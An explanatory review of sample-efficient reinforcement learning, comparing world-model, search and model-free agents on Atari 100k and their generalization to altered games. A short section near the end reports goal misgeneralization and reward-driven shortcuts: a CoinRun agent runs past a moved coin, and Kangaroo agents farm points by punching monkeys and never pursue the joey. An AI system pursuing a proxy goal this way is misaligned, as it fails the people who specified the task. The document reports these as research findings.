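After every eight actions, on average, the agent performs one learning update on 1,024 stored steps, arranged in 16 sequences of 64. Each stored step is therefore used in an average of 1,024 / 8 = 128 updates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, gives this replay ratio for Atari 100k. Each update that includes the leftward move improves the world model's prediction of what the move did. The actor then starts a new 15-step rollout from that moment, and might move left again in one rollout and right in another. If every replayed step starts a rollout, the single real step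 leads to 128 × 15 = 1,920 imagined ones.

That comes to 192 million imagined steps over the whole test, against 15.2 million for SimPLe. Generating codes takes much less computing than generating screens, so DreamerV3 still needs only about 0.1 days per game on one modern graphics processor, while SimPLe would need 5 days on the same hardware. All of this practice is based on the same 100,000 real steps, though. If the world model predicts the ball's bounce wrongly, the agent practises with that error many times.

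Developers can choose how much extra computing to use to reduce the number of samples an agent needs. Hafner and colleagues found that larger networks and higher replay ratios each reduced the real experience DreamerV3 needed on two tasks.

### Transformers, diffusion and objects

Later agents mostly keep this loop and change the world model. IRIS, which Vincent Micheli and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits each screen into a few discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. In the 2023 comparison by Hafner and colleagues, IRIS had a mean human-normalized score of 1.05, compared with 0.33 for SimPLe and 1.25 for DreamerV3. On Breakout, however, IRIS scored 84 points and DreamerV3 scored 10.

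DIAMOND, by Eloi Alonso and colleagues (2024), uses a diffusion model, which generates the next screen by starting from noise and gradually removing it, as image generators do. This preserves small details that can be crucial to play, such as the ball in Breakout.

Simulus uses tokens again, and Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a reward for curiosity. They describe it in *M3*, an early version of the paper in which the agent has that name. Four predictors learn from different parts of the data, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching situations where they disagree, since disagreement suggests that the world model lacks experience there. Performance dropped clearly when Cohen and colleagues removed the bonus, most of all on simulated robots. This benefit wasn't obvious in advance, because the agent may use some of its limited real steps on parts of the game that don't affect the score.

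Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, trained world models to predict which parts of the screen will change as well as what it will look like. Adding this to Simulus gave EASimulus. Their comparison covers four of these agents on all 26 games:

| Agent | What its world model predicts | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Compact codes | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 10 |
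| DIAMOND | Screens, by diffusion | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Simulus | Tokens | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 12 |
| EASimulus | Tokens and changes | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |

The IQM nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, which is real progress in a few years. The table leaves out agents that search ahead during play, such as EfficientZero. EASimulus beats the reference human on fewer than half of the games, only two more than DreamerV3, even though its IQM of 1.00 suggests human-level play. On Private Eye, a detective game with long stretches of exploration, it scores 100 and the human scores 69,571.

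Small differences between agents mean little in these tests, because the same agent's score varies from one comparison to another. Cohen and colleagues reported an IQM of 0.99 for Simulus, but Peng and colleagues got 0.91 when they ran it themselves. EASimulus therefore leads Simulus by 1% using the first figure and 10% using the second. DreamerV3's scores vary even more. It scores 10, 27 and 31 on Breakout in three comparisons, and its Pong score ranges from −4 to 18.

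OC-STORM, by Weipu Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives the world model information about objects as well as pixels. People mark the important objects in a few screens, and a pretrained vision network tracks them through the game. Tracking objects helps with the tiny-ball problem that SimPLe had. On most of the Atari games, OC-STORM improved on STORM, a transformer-based agent with an IQM of 0.56 in Cohen and colleagues' table. It also uses knowledge that isn't counted in the 100,000-step budget, both from the people who marked the objects and from the vision network's earlier training.

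### Minecraft and Craftax

Atari games give frequent rewards, which suits short imagined rollouts. Finding a diamond in Minecraft is a harder test because the player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, starting with a log and ending with an iron pickaxe and the diamond, and earns only one point the first time it gets each item. Every episode uses a new, randomly generated world. All ten DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples, while the other methods they tested found none.

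Even by the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that the agent needs around nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while expert players need 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers also made the task easier than the ordinary game by letting blocks break faster. Breaking a block normally means holding a button for hundreds of steps, which an agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would essentially never do.

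Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a world model on recordings of the game. The model can learn mostly from plain video, with the players' actions labelled in only a small share of the data. The agent first imitated the recorded players, then improved by practising inside the world model. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. Dreamer 4 used no real steps of its own to learn the task, but the recordings came from people who already knew how to find diamonds, which saved the agent the exploration that takes DreamerV3 so long.

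Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft but runs much faster. It has two versions, whose scores are not comparable. One of them, Craftax-classic, recreates an older and simpler game called Crafter. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Antoine Dedieu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that reached 69.66% of the maximum reward in Craftax-classic after one million steps. DreamerV3 reached 53.2% and human experts 65.0%. Like Dyna, their agent learned from both real and imagined steps.

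The full version of Craftax adds a series of dungeon levels with new enemies and equipment, and agents still score low on it after one million steps. EASimulus reached 7.23% of the maximum, which Peng and colleagues describe as a 10% improvement on Simulus, implying that Simulus reached about 6.6%. Daphne Cornelisse's *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (September 2026) reports 71% with plain PPO, a standard method that uses no world model, but that run took 20 billion steps, 20,000 times as many as EASimulus used.

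At one million steps, Simulus clearly beats the model-free methods that Cohen and colleagues compared it with, including a version of PPO with memory. The world model therefore makes learning faster. But nobody has shown that it would get an agent to the deeper levels in, say, a hundred million steps.

### Physical robots

Saving steps matters most on real robots. In the DayDreamer project, Philipp Wu and colleagues (2022) trained four robots with an earlier version of Dreamer, without a simulator. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers then started pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. This is still some of the clearest evidence that practising inside a world model reduces the experience real robots need, although each robot learned only one narrow task.

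More recent work tends to move the learning away from the robot. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple picking and placing for robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data. This is more sample-efficient than DayDreamer if only experience in the new laboratory counts, but the million hours of video should be counted too. *DreamerNav* (2025) applies world models to robot navigation in buildings where people and objects move around. In their 2026 survey, Zidan and colleagues still use DayDreamer as their robotics example and list transferring skills from simulators to real machines among the field's main unsolved problems.

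### Whether the learned models are accurate enough to reuse

The world model seems the part of these agents most likely to carry over to other tasks, if any part can. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is good enough to reuse even for the same game. They trained five agents on Pong, froze each agent's world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, without any further play in the real game. Pong scores run from −21, where the agent loses every point, to 21.

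| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of these agents play Pong very well, but none of the new policies trained inside their world models learned to win. DreamerV3's score fell less only because the original agent was already losing. Across the full set of 26 games, the new policies did worse than the original agents on at least 22 for each world model tested. This comparison leaves out DIAMOND, which needed too much compute to run on every game. Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, so the individual numbers are rough, but the pattern is too consistent to be noise.

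They also examined rollouts generated by the frozen models. The rollouts looked fine when the original agent chose the actions. When a separately trained Pong player chose them, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, and one model stopped responding properly to the player's actions. The simulation lemma guarantees good value estimates only if the model is accurate everywhere, and these models seem to be accurate mainly in the states their own agents usually visit.

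Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model may serve mostly to produce slight variations on recent experience. During normal training, the agent keeps returning to the real game, so new data corrects the model's errors before they do much harm. To test this explanation, they froze the models partway through training and let the agents continue learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was affected less, Simulus didn't get worse, and STORM showed no clear trend. Constant correction is therefore at most part of the explanation.

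Giving the ball's pixels extra weight during training fixed some of the weakness, improving new policies by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models. The best average was still only −1.0, and this fix requires someone to know in advance that the ball matters.

Dreamer 4 shows that a world model can be useful without correction from new play, since its agent practised with no access to the real game. Its training data were far more varied than two hours of one agent's Pong, and its policy started close to the recorded players' behaviour. Both differences would help to avoid the failures that Lu and colleagues found. The Pong results are therefore stronger evidence against reusing models trained on little play than against reusing world models in general. They also don't rule out that a model with poor rollouts has learned visual features that would help in another game.

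### What a score on one game leaves out

The Pong study shows that a world model can capture only the bounces its own agent tends to produce and still score as well on Atari 100k as one that captures how balls bounce in general. Minecraft and Craftax are somewhat more demanding because each episode has a new map. ProcGen, a set of 16 games, is also more demanding because its levels are randomly generated. DreamerV3 did well on ProcGen too, but Hafner and colleagues trained it on an unlimited number of levels, so the result doesn't measure how well it would cope with new levels after training on a limited number.

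Work by Peng and colleagues suggests that a single-game score can fail to measure much of a method's benefit. Adding the prediction of changes to DreamerV3 raised its mean score on Atari 100k by 12%. They also trained agents on simulated robots in a fixed setting, then tested them with random colours and with videos in place of the background. The same addition improved performance in those tests by 45%.

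## Single-game tests of search and repeated reuse of data

DreamerV3 and its relatives learn by practising inside a model that can reconstruct the screen image. Two other approaches have produced some of the highest scores on Atari 100k. In one, the agent searches ahead through a model designed to predict little beyond reward. In the other, the agent has no model to practise in and learns from the same stored steps hundreds of times.

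### How MuZero searches

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an agent from DeepMind. It has three connected networks:

1. A representation network turns recent screens into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
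3. A prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates its value and a policy, meaning how promising each action looks.

Training only requires the reward, value and policy to be accurate, so the hidden state doesn't need enough information to redraw the screen. In Breakout, it could leave out the colour of the bricks if colour didn't affect the score.

Before choosing an action, MuZero runs a tree search, with 50 simulations per search on Atari. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions until it reaches a situation the search hasn't evaluated yet. The value estimate for that situation then updates the estimates for every action along the path. At each point on the way, the search picks the action with the highest

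Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, P(a) is its probability under the policy, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all actions together, and c is a factor that grows slowly with N. Suppose that after 16 simulations the search has tried moving the paddle left 12 times (Q = 0.6, P = 0.6), right 3 times (Q = 0.5, P = 0.3) and staying put once. With c = 1.25, left scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and right scores 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. The search tries right next, even though left looks better so far, because it knows less about right.

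MuZero then picks a real action, favouring those that the search tried most. The policy also learns to favour these actions, so the next search starts with better candidate actions. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, without being given the rules.

MuZero set a record on Atari, but it used 20 billion frames of play. A version called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from old games by searching them again with the latest networks. With 200 million frames per game, its median human-normalized score was 7.31, compared with 2.31 for Rainbow. But in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran their own implementation of MuZero on Atari 100k, which allows only two hours of play per game, and its median score was 0.23, well below the best model-free method of the time.

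### What EfficientZero added

Ye and colleagues traced this failure to three problems and built EfficientZero to fix them.

MuZero's model had too little to learn from, since a reward is a single number and is often zero. EfficientZero also trains the predicted next hidden state to match the one that the representation network computes from the real next screen. This self-supervised consistency gives the model hundreds of numbers to predict at every step. It mattered most of the three changes, and removing it lowered the mean score from 1.94 to 0.88. Ye and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct screens from the predicted hidden states. That network could recover the basic picture only when the model had been trained with consistency.

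Another problem was predicting exactly when a reward would arrive. If the paddle stands still while the ball flies past in Pong, it is easy to predict that the player will lose a point, but hard to predict on which step. EfficientZero therefore predicts the value prefix, the sum of rewards over the next few steps, instead of each reward separately. Without this change, its mean score was 1.48.

The last problem was stale data. If the agent missed an easy ball in Breakout early in training, the recorded rewards make that situation look bad, even though the current policy would have hit the ball. EfficientZero uses fewer recorded rewards from older data and estimates the rest by running a new search with the current policy. Without this correction, the mean score was 1.47.

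With all three changes, EfficientZero had a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09, and beat the reference human on 14 of the 26 games. DQN needed 500 times as much play to reach a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96.

The consistency result partly contradicts the idea behind MuZero, which was to predict only what matters for the score. That works when data is plentiful, but with two hours of play the agent learns much faster if it also has to predict what the game will do. DreamerV3 also depended mostly on reconstructing the screen.

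*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to robot control, where an action can be any amount of force, so the search can't list every option. Instead, the search samples a set of candidate actions, some from the current policy and some from a more spread-out version of it. It then repeatedly drops the weaker candidates and uses its remaining simulations on the others. For older data, the agent also learns from the average value of all the paths it simulated, except early in training, when the model is still unreliable.

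EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks and raised the mean normalized score on Atari 100k to 2.43 and the median to 1.29. Breakout and Demon Attack, with normalized scores of about 13.8 and 12.4, account for roughly two fifths of the mean. On Freeway, EfficientZero V2 scored 0, while the original EfficientZero scored 21.8 and the human player scored 29.6.

### Using each step hundreds of times

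Model-free agents such as DQN also store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of learning updates per real step. DQN makes one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, while some later agents make eight or more updates per step.

Suppose each update uses a batch of 32 stored steps. At a replay ratio of 8, an agent makes 800,000 updates over the 100,000 steps of Atari 100k, and uses each step 8 × 32 = 256 times on average. At DQN's ratio, it would use each step 8 times. Batch size affects this average as much as the number of updates does, so Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) multiply the two in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* and call the result replay volume. By this definition, DreamerV3's figure of 128 is a replay volume.

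Early steps are reused far more than the average, and late steps far less. An agent that samples evenly from everything it has stored so far will use its 1,000th step about 256 × ln(100,000 / 1,000) ≈ 1,180 times by the end, but its 90,000th step only about 27 times. The early steps come from nearly random play, and a network that trains on them this heavily can fit their quirks so closely that it has trouble learning from better play later. In Q-learning the problem can get worse over time, because the network's training targets depend partly on its own value estimates.

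Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described this overfitting to early experience in 2022 and proposed periodically resetting the network's last layers to random values. The agent keeps its stored steps, so it can relearn quickly from data that now includes better play. A reset therefore requires extra computation but no new samples. In 2023 Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues also moved the earlier layers partway towards random values, which allowed replay ratios of up to 16.

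Their agent, SR-SPR, built on SPR (self-predictive representations), a 2021 method by Max Schwarzer and colleagues that trains a network to predict its own codes for the next few screens. This is very similar to EfficientZero's consistency training, except that the agent uses the predictions only to learn useful codes, never to plan.

### Bigger, Better, Faster

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, combined these ideas with a much larger network in an agent called BBF. Simply enlarging SR-SPR's network made its scores collapse. BBF avoided this with several changes:

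- Each reset moves the earlier layers 50% of the way towards random values, compared with 20% in SR-SPR. At a replay ratio of 8, a reset happens every 5,000 real steps.
- After a reset, the agent first learns from the rewards of the next 10 steps at once, then gradually shortens this to 3. A long stretch spreads information about rewards quickly, which helps a freshly reset network, but it leads to less accurate values in the end.
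- Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so the agent gives distant rewards more weight once it has learned the basics.
- Weight decay, which constantly pulls the network's parameters towards zero, limits overfitting.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as the most important ingredient, followed by the higher replay ratio and the resets. Removing self-prediction also hurt BBF substantially. Schwarzer and colleagues compared it with earlier agents:

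| Agent | Runs per game | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 100 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 6 |
| SR-SPR | 30 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 9 |
| EfficientZero | 3 | 1.95 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 14 |
| BBF | 50 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |

BBF and EfficientZero perform about equally well on this evidence. BBF has a slightly higher IQM, while EfficientZero has a higher median and beats the human on more games. Learning Atari games from two hours of play therefore doesn't require a learned model or search.

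Schwarzer and colleagues also let the model-free agents play for a million steps. SPR and SR-SPR stopped improving, and SR-SPR's lead over SPR disappeared. BBF kept its lead, and by the end it matched what Rainbow achieves in 20 million steps.

### Newer model-free agents

Some recent work aims for breadth rather than the highest Atari score. MR.Q (Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) adds self-prediction and reward prediction to a model-free agent. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *NASDAQ* that MR.Q is competitive with leading model-based agents across several domains. Their own agent, also called NASDAQ, predicts the next screen itself, rather than an encoding of it, and the total reward over the next few steps. It outperformed MR.Q on simulated robots, but their IQMs on Atari 100k were nearly equal, at 0.42 for NASDAQ and 0.41 for MR.Q. In the same comparison, DreamerV3 reached 0.54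 with a network about 40 times larger.

Both agents score far below BBF. The more interesting result is that removing NASDAQ's two predictions cut its IQM from 0.42 to 0.23. Predicting what comes next also turned out to be important in EfficientZero and BBF, although the three agents otherwise learn in quite different ways.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tried to improve BBF. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, trains five BBF networks and averages their value estimates. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to favour actions whose values it has overestimated by chance. Averaging reduces these errors. MeanQ-BBF had an IQM of 0.96, against 0.84 for BBF. A single network of about the same total size had an IQM of 0.72, so the benefit didn't come from size alone.

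The original BBF result was 1.045, which would put BBF ahead of MeanQ-BBF instead of behind it. That result used a replay ratio of 8 and 50 runs per game, while the 0.84 used a replay ratio of 2 and five runs per game. BBF improves steadily as the replay ratio rises, so the difference in replay ratio probably explains much of the gap. But the gap of about 0.2 between the two BBF results is larger than the 0.12 improvement from averaging, so which agent looks better depends on which BBF result is used.

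Only the comparison within one study, under the same conditions, is informative, and even that does not account for MeanQ-BBF using about eight times as much compute as BBF. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 takes about four times as many updates, and the original results suggest that this helps at least as much as switching to MeanQ-BBF. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to benefit from a higher ratio too, but they lacked the compute to test this.

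### Searching on robots

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, combined the two approaches on simulated robot arms. Their method, QWM, trains its policy and value function only on real steps (here, steps in the simulator) and uses a world model only to choose actions. The policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts what each would lead to, and the value function scores both the actions and the predicted outcomes. In most of their experiments, QWM worked best when it looked only two steps ahead and gave the predicted outcomes fairly little weight.

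QWM limits the damage from a poor model. If a model error leads the agent to choose a bad action, the agent then learns from what really happened. An agent that learns from imagined play can absorb the model's errors into its policy, as the Pong experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest.

QWM learned faster than the same Q-learning methods without search on tasks such as placing a can or fitting a nut onto a peg. Within the same number of steps, EfficientZero V2 succeeded only on the easiest of four tasks, lifting an object. The comparison with and without search is more informative because it isolates the effect of search. QWM's world model had also trained on demonstrations of the tasks, so the result drew on more experience than the steps the robot took during learning.

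### Reusable skills over a longer budget

Two hours of play has never been enough for games that require long exploration. On Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 and BBF scored 41, no better than EASimulus. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) used the usual Atari budget of 200 million frames per game on ten hard games, including Private Eye.

Their agent, Wayfarer, learns options, which are sequences of actions that it can choose as a single decision. To find useful ones, it learns features of the screen that change slowly as it plays, such as which part of a building the player is in. If u is one of these features, the agent trains one option to increase it and another to decrease it. The reward for the first is

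u(screen n steps later) − u(current screen)

and the reward for the second is the negative of this. The options therefore tend to carry the player between distant parts of the game, even where there are no points to earn on the way. Wayfarer also learns to predict its own actions from the screens before and after them, which steers the features away from things it can't influence, such as a timer.

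In Private Eye, Wayfarer learned a single option that travels through streets and passages to a gun the player needs. Making the same trip one action at a time takes around 600 correct decisions. Across the ten games, Wayfarer had an IQM of 0.65, ahead of Rainbow and about level with DreamerV3. In shorter runs of 100 million frames, its score with options was 1.44 times its score without them.

In one result that goes beyond learning a single task, Lintunen and Machado took options that Wayfarer had learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and ran them in rooms the agent had never seen. With these options, the agent still climbed down ladders, used ropes and avoided deadly skulls. General competence would require this kind of reuse, but the evidence is limited to two hand-picked options in one game, and Lintunen and Machado call their evidence of this kind anecdotal.

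### How much an Atari 100k score can show

The test has served its main purpose well. Researchers used it to show that agents could learn from far less play than once thought, and they identified the methods responsible by removing one component at a time. The test's weaknesses matter more when people use its scores as evidence about intelligence or general competence.

Researchers develop their agents on the same 26 Atari games on which they report results. To see whether this had inflated BBF's results, Schwarzer and colleagues trained it on 29 other Atari games. Those games were harder, but BBF's design choices generally helped more on them. On both sets, BBF with 100,000 steps per game roughly matched DQN with 500 times as much data. BBF's methods therefore also work outside the 26 games, but most agents have not been tested this way.

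Small differences in score remain unreliable. EfficientZero's results come from three training runs, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated that measuring a median precisely takes 50 to 100 runs. The EfficientZero paper also gives two sets of results, with a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09 in the table but a mean of 1.90 and a median of 1.16 in the text. SPR has an IQM of 0.34 in the BBF comparison and 0.43 in the NASDAQ comparison.

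The budget also doesn't limit computing. EfficientZero and BBF score similarly, but EfficientZero trained for 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores, while BBF needed 10 hours on half a graphics processor and a single CPU.

The human reference player had about two hours to practise, which matches the agents' budget, but was a professional games tester with a great deal of earlier experience, so the comparison is less direct. BBF has an IQM above 1 but scores below that player on 14 of the 26 games. Its optimality gap, the average shortfall from a score of 1, is 0.34.

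Eugene Vinitsky, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (August 2026) that every benchmark result is an implicit claim about generalization. For Atari 100k, that claim could be about the training method or the trained agent. BBF's results on the 29 extra games are good evidence that its training method works beyond the games used to develop it. But BBF, like DQN, trained a new network for each game, so these results provide no evidence that an agent trained on one game can play another.

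## Tests on altered versions of the training game

The smallest step beyond a single game is an altered version of the same game. Researchers train an agent on one version, freeze the agent so that it can't learn any more, and measure how much its score drops on another. They may change how the game looks, how it behaves, or only the layout of its levels.

### Breakout with a raised paddle

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a model-free method from DeepMind, on ordinary Breakout, then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points per game on the altered version, or 11.1 if it also received labels for the objects on the screen. They did not report its score on ordinary Breakout, so the size of the drop is unknown. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), by Shani Gamrian and Yoav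 Goldberg, reports scores for both the original and altered games. Their A3C agent scored over 400 on the original and at most 3 on variants where the ball and paddle worked exactly as before.

Kansky and colleagues' agent, the Schema Network, did much better. It learns short rules about what happens when objects are near each other, such as a ball meeting a brick, and plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. After training for only 100,000 frames on a small version of Breakout, it averaged 36 points on the standard version and 41 with the raised paddle. It had advantages over DQN and its successors, since it was given the objects ready-made and the game contained no randomness. But its scores show that a model of how balls bounce can carry over to a changed game if it consists of the right kind of rules.

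Many Atari games also have built-in modes, which the designers added for variety. Jesse Farebrother and colleagues used these in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). They trained DQN on the default mode for 50 million frames and tested it on others. In Freeway, the player earns a point each time a chicken crosses a busy road. In another mode of the game, DQN averaged 0.1 points, so it almost never got a chicken across.

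In the same year, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that agents can memorize large sets of mazes. Agents could even master mazes with randomly reassigned rewards, where there was no general rule to learn. Agents that all earned the maximum reward in training sometimes performed very differently on new mazes, so a perfect training score doesn't show whether an agent has learned a general rule or memorized the mazes.

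### How many levels close the gap

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The game let them control how much variety an agent sees. They trained agents on a fixed number of levels and tested them on new ones from the same generator. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and a gap between training and test performance remained at 16,000. In a second game, where the agent sees only a 9-by-9 patch of a maze, the gap was still sizeable with 20,000 training levels.

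Cobbe and colleagues followed this with ProcGen. In some of its games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen ones. Beyond a certain point, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels, even though there was more to learn. Greater variety therefore seems to help agents find general rules, as well as making those rules more necessary.

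These numbers are specific to the networks and training budgets tested, but they suggest that a single ordinary Atari game, which usually starts from the same screen, has far too little variety for an agent to learn to handle altered versions.

### Easier games, lower scores

A lower score on a harder version of a game proves little, because people would do worse too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* therefore concentrates on changes that should make games easier, or at least no harder. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers built HackAtari, which overwrites values in the console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, it holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

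The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or over 900 hours of play. For comparison, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, then played a changed version for 15 minutes. The table shows scores before and after the change for people and two model-free agents, PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of a game at once and used a larger network than most other agents.

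| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: cars don't move | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
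| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

A change can also alter what random play earns, so the researchers subtracted the random score in each version:

performance change = [(changed score − random) − (original score − random)] / |original score − random|

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO therefore fell from 38.6 points above random to 5.6 in the altered version, a drop of 85%. People went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55%. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of them, and the other pixel-based agents did worse.

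The comparison favours people somewhat. They always played the changed version last, after the most practice, and could adapt to it as they played. An agent's score can also drop a lot and still be respectable. PPO's −15 in the easier Pong equals the human score in the original, and its 1,158 in Space Invaders is still four times the human score. But none of this explains PPO's fall from 391 to 4 in Breakout, where only the colour of the paddle and ball had changed.

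*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly, for instance to move the ladders in Kangaroo. As in earlier work, PPO agents trained on 15 of these games lost points under most of the changes, including simplifications.

The size of the average drop depends heavily on which changes researchers include. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found that a pixel-based PPO agent lost only 7% of its score on their selection of HackAtari changes, but 88% when they shifted the whole picture slightly. The original HackAtari results also include harmless changes, such as turning all the bricks in Breakout red, after which PPO scored 413 instead of 391. Agents fail on some alterations that look trivial to people but not others, and it is hard to predict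 which.

### Why agents fail

The simplest cause is too little variety in training. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Niels Justesen and colleagues trained agents on single levels of a simple version of Zelda. The agents scored close to the maximum on their own level but often did worse than random play on others. Training on four levels helped only slightly. An agent trained on one level can do perfectly well by memorizing the route, and nothing in its training favours a more general strategy.

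Shortcuts are a different problem, because adding more of the same training doesn't remove them. The opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. PPO learned to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle, which is why it plays badly when the opponent stands still. More games of ordinary Pong would only reinforce this habit. The shortcut was also hard to spot, because maps of which pixels mattered to the network highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, so the agent seemed to be following the ball.

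An agent can also memorize a sequence of actions and barely use the screen. Marlos Machado and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that searches for a good fixed sequence. It did well on Atari games without randomness, but its scores fell sharply when the console randomly replaced a quarter of its choices with the previous action. With this rule, a sequence of 20 different actions goes as planned only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of the time. The HackAtari agents trained and played with such random repeats, so memorized sequences can't explain their failures. Atari 100k agents generally train without random repeats, so memorization is a more plausible concern for them.

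Finally, an agent may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) called this goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level, then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it ran past the coin to the right end of the level. It had learned general skills, but many more levels of the same kind would not have corrected its goal. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

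Kangaroo looks similar, but the cause is different. The player is supposed to climb to a lost joey, but agents stay and punch monkeys instead. Punching monkeys earns points, so the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given. Without the monkeys, they scored 0, even though the path to the joey was clear.

### Whether sample-efficient agents generalize better

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained versions of MuZero on 500 levels of each ProcGen game and tested them on new levels. To isolate the effect of the model, they also built a Q-learning agent with the same network and replay system. Scores are scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest possible score in each game.

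| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also recognizes which screens can follow | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own later codes | 0.64 |

Learning a model helped even when the agent didn't use it to choose actions, and searching with the model helped a little more. The largest gain came from self-supervision, or learning to predict aspects of the game other than reward. SPR and BBF use the last method in the table. The same techniques also sped up learning. MuZero with the method in the fifth row needed 10 million frames to match plain MuZero's performance at 30 million.

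To test whether faster learners do better on new levels only because they have become better at the game, Anand and colleagues compared agents with equal scores on the training levels. Those with self-supervision still generally did better on new levels, which is good evidence that a technique for learning faster can also produce more general knowledge.

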